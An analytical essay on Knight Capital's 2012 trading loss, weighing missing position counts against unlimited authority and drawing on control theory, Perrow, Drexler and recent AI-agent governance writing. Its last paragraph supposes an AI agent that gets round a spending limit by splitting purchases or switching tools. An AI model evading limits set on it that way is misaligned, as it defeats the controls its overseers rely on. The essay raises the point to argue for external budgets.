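One explanation of Knight's loss is that SMARS combined wide authority with narrow knowledge. Authority here means what a system can do without further approval, and knowledge means the data it holds and uses to decide what to do next. The explanation can be set out as an argument:

1. SMARS could commit Knight's capital, and nothing enforced an upper bound.
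2. The code that ran held no account of its fills, positions or losses.
3. If it had held such an account, it would have stopped.
4. Therefore, narrow knowledge joined to wide authority caused the loss.

It is nearly right to say that the loss came from too much authority, and partly right to say that it came from too little knowledge. But the router would not have stopped merely because it kept a record of its positions.

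### How much authority SMARS had

Knight never meant SMARS to have much authority. Its job that morning was to fill 212 small customer orders, worth less than $3 million in total if they averaged 500 shares at $27 a share. But the router could do far more than that, because Knight relied on financial controls that, the SEC found, could not prevent orders from going out. That morning it built up long positions worth nearly ten times the cash the whole group had held a month earlier.

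An employee who is told to buy fuel for a delivery van and given a company card with no spending limit is in a similar position. The card allows more than the instructions do, but nobody notices as long as the employee buys only fuel.

Knight gave SMARS a small job but had no control that kept the router's spending in proportion to it, so the phrase "too much authority" is misleading if it suggests that the job was too large. The router's price band did not cover these orders.

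### What the running code lacked

Power Peg had no usable count of its fills and, as far as the public record shows, no account of Knight's positions or losses. It had never needed an account of positions or losses to stop at the right time. On 1 August the other seven servers handled their orders correctly at the opening, and nothing in the SEC's order suggests that their new code tracked positions or losses. So the lack of those accounts can't explain why the eighth server went wrong, though an account of positions could have limited the damage.

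The Power Peg program had too little information, but Knight as a whole did not. Another component had recorded that the orders were filled, and the surplus shares were accumulating in the firm's 33 Account.

### Why an account would not have been enough

A record of positions can't stop trading unless it is paired with a limit and linked to some action, as the 33 Account showed. If Power Peg had accurately logged every share it bought but had no limit, it would have recorded all 397 million shares without stopping.

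The argument works if its third step is strengthened to require that Power Peg compare a count of fills with the size of the parent order, as it did until 2005.

Knight could also have prevented the large loss by enforcing the limit on the 33 Account, even without repairing the count. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Power Peg's count works | Power Peg's count is broken |
|---|---|---|
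| **33 Account limit blocks orders** | No surplus shares | Surplus shares until the account reaches $2 million |
| **33 Account limit blocks nothing** | No surplus shares | Surplus shares until staff stop the router |

A loss of over $400 million required both too little knowledge and too much authority. Correcting either fault would have prevented nearly all of it, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the loss came from each.

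An enforced limit would have been the more useful of the two corrections, because Knight could not know in advance which fault would occur. A working count would have protected Knight only against overfilling an order. A limit would also have worked if the router had bought the wrong stock, or sold when it should have bought, as long as the positions went into an account that had one.

### The botched installation and the size of the loss

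One objection is that the loss had a much simpler cause, which is that a technician missed a server. If he had not, Power Peg would have stayed dormant and the loss would not have happened.

The missed server explains why the trouble began on 1 August, but not why Knight lost $457.6 million instead of the $140,000 or less it would have lost if the 33 Account's limit had blocked orders. The SEC made a similar distinction. It listed the unchecked installation, the neglected e-mails and the missing retest, and then wrote that the lack of controls in SMARS had made these shortcomings "more consequential". In its introduction, it warned that without controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error" into an extreme event.

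The cause of an event can also affect its size. Knight had no general control on erroneous orders in October 2011 either, when its Lead Market Making desk traded on test data, yet it lost only $7.5 million. With the same weakness, it lost about 60 times as much in 2012. The particular fault mattered because it determined how fast the unwanted positions grew and how hard they were to recognise. The rollback then made the loss larger by spreading the fault to more servers. A limit on positions would have made these differences much less important.

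Petricek describes another way to keep an installation error small. In his imaginary class, a student proposes using a new kind of message for the new feature instead of reusing the flag. The old server would have crashed when it received a message it could not handle, and a supervising program would have restarted it while the updated servers kept running. The student is thinking of Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone systems that have to run for years. Erlang users call this approach "let it crash".

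The old server would have had no more knowledge under this scheme than it had on 1 August, but it would have stopped because it had no instruction for the message. Repeated crashes on one server would also have pointed technicians to the fault. A program can therefore be safe with very little knowledge if it stops whenever it receives something unfamiliar. Power Peg was dangerous because the old code had an outdated instruction for the flag.

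### Whether a plain cap needs any knowledge

If a $2 million cap would have saved the firm, Knight may seem to have needed no better knowledge. A cap can work even if nobody detects a broken count, tells a customer's order from a surplus one, or forecasts a loss.

But a program can't enforce a position cap without keeping a small model of the firm's exposure. For a $2 million gross position limit, it needs the number of shares held long and short in each stock, their prices, and preferably the orders still outstanding. It has to update these figures as trades happen and compare the total with $2 million.

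Simpler caps need less. A limit of 100 child orders per parent order needs only a counter, and does not require prices or execution reports. A prepaid account goes further, because the router itself has to count nothing. If Knight had been able to give SMARS a separate account containing $2 million, with no credit, the firm holding the account would have refused purchases once the money ran out. The record would still have existed, but in the account and not in the router. (Short sales would have needed a separate rule, since selling brings money in.)

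An electrical fuse is a harder case for the view that every limit needs a model, because it stores no number and makes no calculation. Its wire heats up as the current rises, and melts and breaks the circuit when the current is too high. But the fuse still works only because the wire's temperature follows the current.

Knight needed something that changed as the exposure grew and could cut off the orders. The objection is right that this did not require a system that understood trading. Whether to call it a model depends partly on how "model" is defined, and the best-known mathematical result on the subject depends on the same definition.

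### Conant and Ashby's theorem

People often cite a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 as proof that control requires a model. Both men worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they wanted to show that anyone designing a good regulator must build a model, which engineers had regarded as one option among several.

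Their regulator responds to a system, and the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. In the proof, *S* stands for the possible states of the system, *R* for the possible responses and *Z* for the possible outcomes. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

*H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)*

Here *p(z)* is the probability of outcome *z*, and the formula sums over all outcomes. Entropy measures how much the outcomes vary. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and with two outcomes it is highest when they are equally likely.

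A simplified router should send another child order when the parent order is unfilled and stop when it is full. Suppose each state occurs half of the time. A router with a working count is always correct, so the entropy of its outcome (correct or wrong) is zero. Power Peg without its count always sends, so it is correct half of the time and the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

The proof has two main steps:

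1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could then use one of the responses more often and the other less, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. This would lower the entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
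2. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator loses nothing by always using one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response for each state.

Mathematicians call such a rule a mapping from *S* to *R*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a mapping a model of the system, because it translates the system's states into responses. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but call them unnecessarily complex.

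The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A mapping from states to responses counts as a model even if the response is the same in every state. The broken Power Peg always sent another order, so it counted as a model even though it was not an optimal regulator. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success by itself, because a router that did the same wrong thing every time would have an entropy of zero too.

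Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. His main objection is that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect information about the system's state. Such a regulator does not have to work anything out, and would count as a model even if it simply copied the state as its response. Wentworth repairs the theorem for imperfect information, but the repaired version shows only that a simple optimal regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state and then chose a response, whether or not it contains such an estimate.

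He then gives four conditions under which a regulator really does have to keep a model inside it:

- It has to make the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so it has to store some of it for later.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- Later information can present it with many different decisions, enough that any difference in what it believes about the system would matter to at least one of them.

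Under these conditions, the regulator stores the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the system's states, given the evidence so far. A router meets the second condition because execution reports arrive one after another. It does not meet the fourth when filling an order, because each time it faces the same decision of whether to send more or stop. For that decision it needs only the number of shares left to fill, and it can discard everything else about the earlier trades. Wentworth's result therefore supports the view that Power Peg needed its count, but gives no reason to think it needed a model of Knight's finances.

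A more recent theorem applies to every successful regulator, but uses a looser definition of a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call a system a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently as it receives new information, and acting to keep its goal satisfied.

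The beliefs an observer attributes to a system may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open and has only one internal state. An observer may credit it with the belief that the door is in an acceptable position, but that belief never changes, and they doubt that anyone should take it seriously. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must always begin by building a model.

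None of these results proves that Knight lost money because SMARS lacked a model. A router whose spending is limited by a prepaid account is much like the doorstop, because the limit comes mostly from its surroundings. The facts of that morning support a count or a cap at Knight better than the theorem does.

### Keeping the check separate from the program

Building more knowledge into Power Peg might not have prevented the loss, because the added code could have failed with the rest of the program. If Knight had added a loss model to the SMARS code in July 2012, the technician would have left it off the eighth server along with the other new code. If Knight had added one to Power Peg before 2005, the reorganisation that disabled the count could have disabled the model too. Knight therefore needed a check that ran outside the program it was checking.

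Engineers call a fault that disables several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. Its effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a router has a probability *p* of a serious fault in a given year, and a check has a probability *c* of failing for reasons of its own. Let *q* be the share of router faults that also disable the check. Then

*probability that both fail = p × [q + (1 − q) × c]*

The table assumes that *p* is 1 percent. These figures are invented, because nobody has published failure rates for Knight's systems.

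| Share of router faults that also disable the check | Both fail, if the check otherwise fails 1% of the time | Both fail, if it otherwise fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 917 | 1 in 991 |
| 50% | 1 in 198 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of the faults affect both the router and its check, the two are about 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their faults were completely independent. Making the check ten times as reliable would then hardly help. Knight would have gained more from a crude check on a separate machine than from a sophisticated one inside SMARS, its order router.

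A check on the router needs its own software releases and data as well as its own machine. A check that Knight installed in the same release as the router code, or that read Power Peg's own count, would have shared the router's faults. A better check would have taken execution reports directly from the exchanges and had its own means of disconnecting the router. It would also have had to keep up with heavy trading, which PMON, though separate, could not do.

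Carefully separated systems can still fail together. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes an incident at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff. Its network provider had laid two high-speed cables under the Atlantic, far apart so that one accident would not break both. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor severed both cables.

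*From latent risk to market collapse* applies the Swiss Cheese Model from safety research to flash crashes. The model pictures each defence as a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The paper recommends diversifying defences as well as layering them. Diversity lowers *q* in the table, because two slices with holes in the same places give little more protection than one.

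### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have been sceptical of all these remedies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. As Min and Borch explain, he attributed this to two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, the output of one part goes straight into the next, leaving little slack or time to intervene. He also thought added safety devices often make things worse, because they create new interactions and make people overconfident.

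The events at Knight that morning fit Perrow's description well. A flag, a count moved seven years earlier and one missed server combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and an attempted repair spread the fault. The coupling was tight, since the router could fill an order and begin overfilling it in less than a second. If Perrow was right, it may seem pointless to ask what information any one part of the system had.

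Perrow's theory explains the fault better than it explains the loss. Knight probably could not have listed every way its programs might interact, but it could have limited what the router spent without foreseeing the interaction. A position limit loosens the coupling by putting a barrier between a faulty program and the firm's capital. The limit would add a new part that could fail or stop good orders, as Perrow warned, but a false stop at Knight would have cost far less than the failure it guarded against.

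In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues also criticize Perrow's normal accident theory, arguing that both it and its main rival use narrow definitions and confuse reliability with safety. A reliable system consistently does what its instructions require, while a safe one avoids unacceptable harm. Knight's eighth server was reliable in this sense because it executed its code for 45 minutes without breaking down, but it would have been much safer if it had crashed at 9:31.

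The rival theory concerns high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents. Researchers attribute this record to habits such as reporting small failures, distrusting simple explanations, and letting the person with the most expertise take charge in an emergency. Min and Borch looked for these habits in finance. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, and the two of them studied Tyler Capital closely.

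When the cables broke, Tyler Capital's trading system could keep running because it was on a server next to the exchange's computers in Illinois. The firm had lost only its fast connection for monitoring orders. Its head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool, judged it inadequate, and used the kill switch. Knight's staff could see huge positions on a screen but left the router connected.

The comparison favours good habits but shows their limits. Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes to stop, though it might have acted faster if its trading had been going wrong. Min and Borch conclude that firms may need automatic controls as well as alert staff. They quote Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, who points out that people are present when a fully autonomous system is designed and tested but not while it operates. Good habits cannot correct such a system in time while it is running.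 Tyler Capital is also a favourable case, since Min and Borch chose a firm that was unusually committed to these practices and willing to be named.

Perrow's pessimism is more convincing for the market as a whole. In the 2010 flash crash, trading pauses that protected individual firms did harm when many firms paused together. Min and Borch give late data as one reason for the pauses. The New York Stock Exchange's data for several stocks reached the public feed more than 20 seconds late on average that day, while its direct feeds to trading firms were only about 0.008 seconds late. Many firms' programs compared the two feeds and stopped trading when they didn't match. The official investigators thought these pauses did not play a dominant part in the crash, though later researchers disagreed.

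When firms have orders to sell automatically once losses reach a set level, each sale lowers the price, and the lower price may trigger the next firm's order. An automatic loss limit at Knight would therefore have been safer for the market if it had stopped the router than if it had made the firm sell its holdings at once.

### Drexler's bounded services

Bounds are central to *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Rather than picturing advanced AI as a single agent with open-ended goals, Drexler argued, developers could build many services, each performing a particular task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, receives a text, uses a limited amount of computing power, returns the translation and stops.

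SMARS had at most one of the three bounds, although it looks like such a service on paper. It received an order, filled it and reported back, and it had no wider goals.

| Bound | What Knight intended | What limited the router on 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fill the customer's order | Nothing, once the count no longer worked |
| Time | Stop when the order was full | Nothing, until staff intervened |
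| Resources | Trade no more than the customer had ordered | Nothing, apart from the shares on offer |

Power Peg's intended limits on time and resources both depended on its limit on the task, so once it could not tell that the task was finished, it had no other limit to stop it. A separate time limit would have reduced the loss. At the morning's average pace, SMARS traded about 1.5 million shares every ten seconds. If it had abandoned every parent order after ten seconds, and no other program had resubmitted them, Knight would have lost about $1.7 million at the average loss per share. But a time limit that short would also have cancelled good orders, because customers may be willing to wait all day for the price they set. A limit on resources suits a router better because waiting longer does not increase the number of shares a customer needs.

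Knight's loss is consistent with Drexler's argument, because he asked for bounded resources and SMARS had no such bounds. But it counts against the more casual idea that a system is safe because its task is narrow. The bounds must also apply to the services combined, as a firm-wide threshold applies to all of a broker's trading desks combined.

### Knight in recent writing on AI agents

Some recent writers on automation and AI use Knight as a warning, but they draw different lessons from it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* presents it as a case of much autonomy and little monitoring. Chandratre and Datar use it to show why firms should remove old feature flags.

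*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists Knight among the real-world failures in its chapter on data quality, lineage and provenance. The case fits awkwardly there, because the customers' orders were correct and the market data was not the problem. Lineage, the record of where a piece of information came from, does apply to the 33 Account, because staff could not quickly trace its positions to SMARS.

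The book's distinction between access control and action control, drawn by Darapaneni and colleagues, fits Knight much better. Access control governs the data a system may use, while action control governs, at the moment the system acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Their proposed controls include a function they call "budget and breaker". SMARS was allowed to connect to the exchanges and send orders, so a check of its permissions would have approved all of them. A budget would have added up what the orders had already cost, and a breaker would have cut the router off when the total was too high.

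Like Knight's router, an AI agent that can spend money or change records needs an enforced limit on the total effect of its actions, however harmless each one looks. A more capable model still needs that limit, because it may be trained on a great deal of financial text and still lack the current balance. Even access to the balance may not prevent a loss, since the shopkeeping model in Project Vend had that access and still lost money.

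In other respects, SMARS was easier to limit than an AI agent. It did one kind of thing, and Knight could measure its exposure in dollars. An agent with access to e-mail, files and a bank account can do several kinds of harm, and a spending limit will not prevent it from deleting a file or sending a confidential document to the wrong person. SMARS also ran fixed instructions, so it would not have looked for another way to send its orders if a limit had blocked them. An agent that can choose its own methods might split a purchase into smaller ones or try a different tool. Knight's experience is good evidence for putting a budget outside the program that spends it, but it does not show whether such a budget would hold against a program that could search for ways around it.
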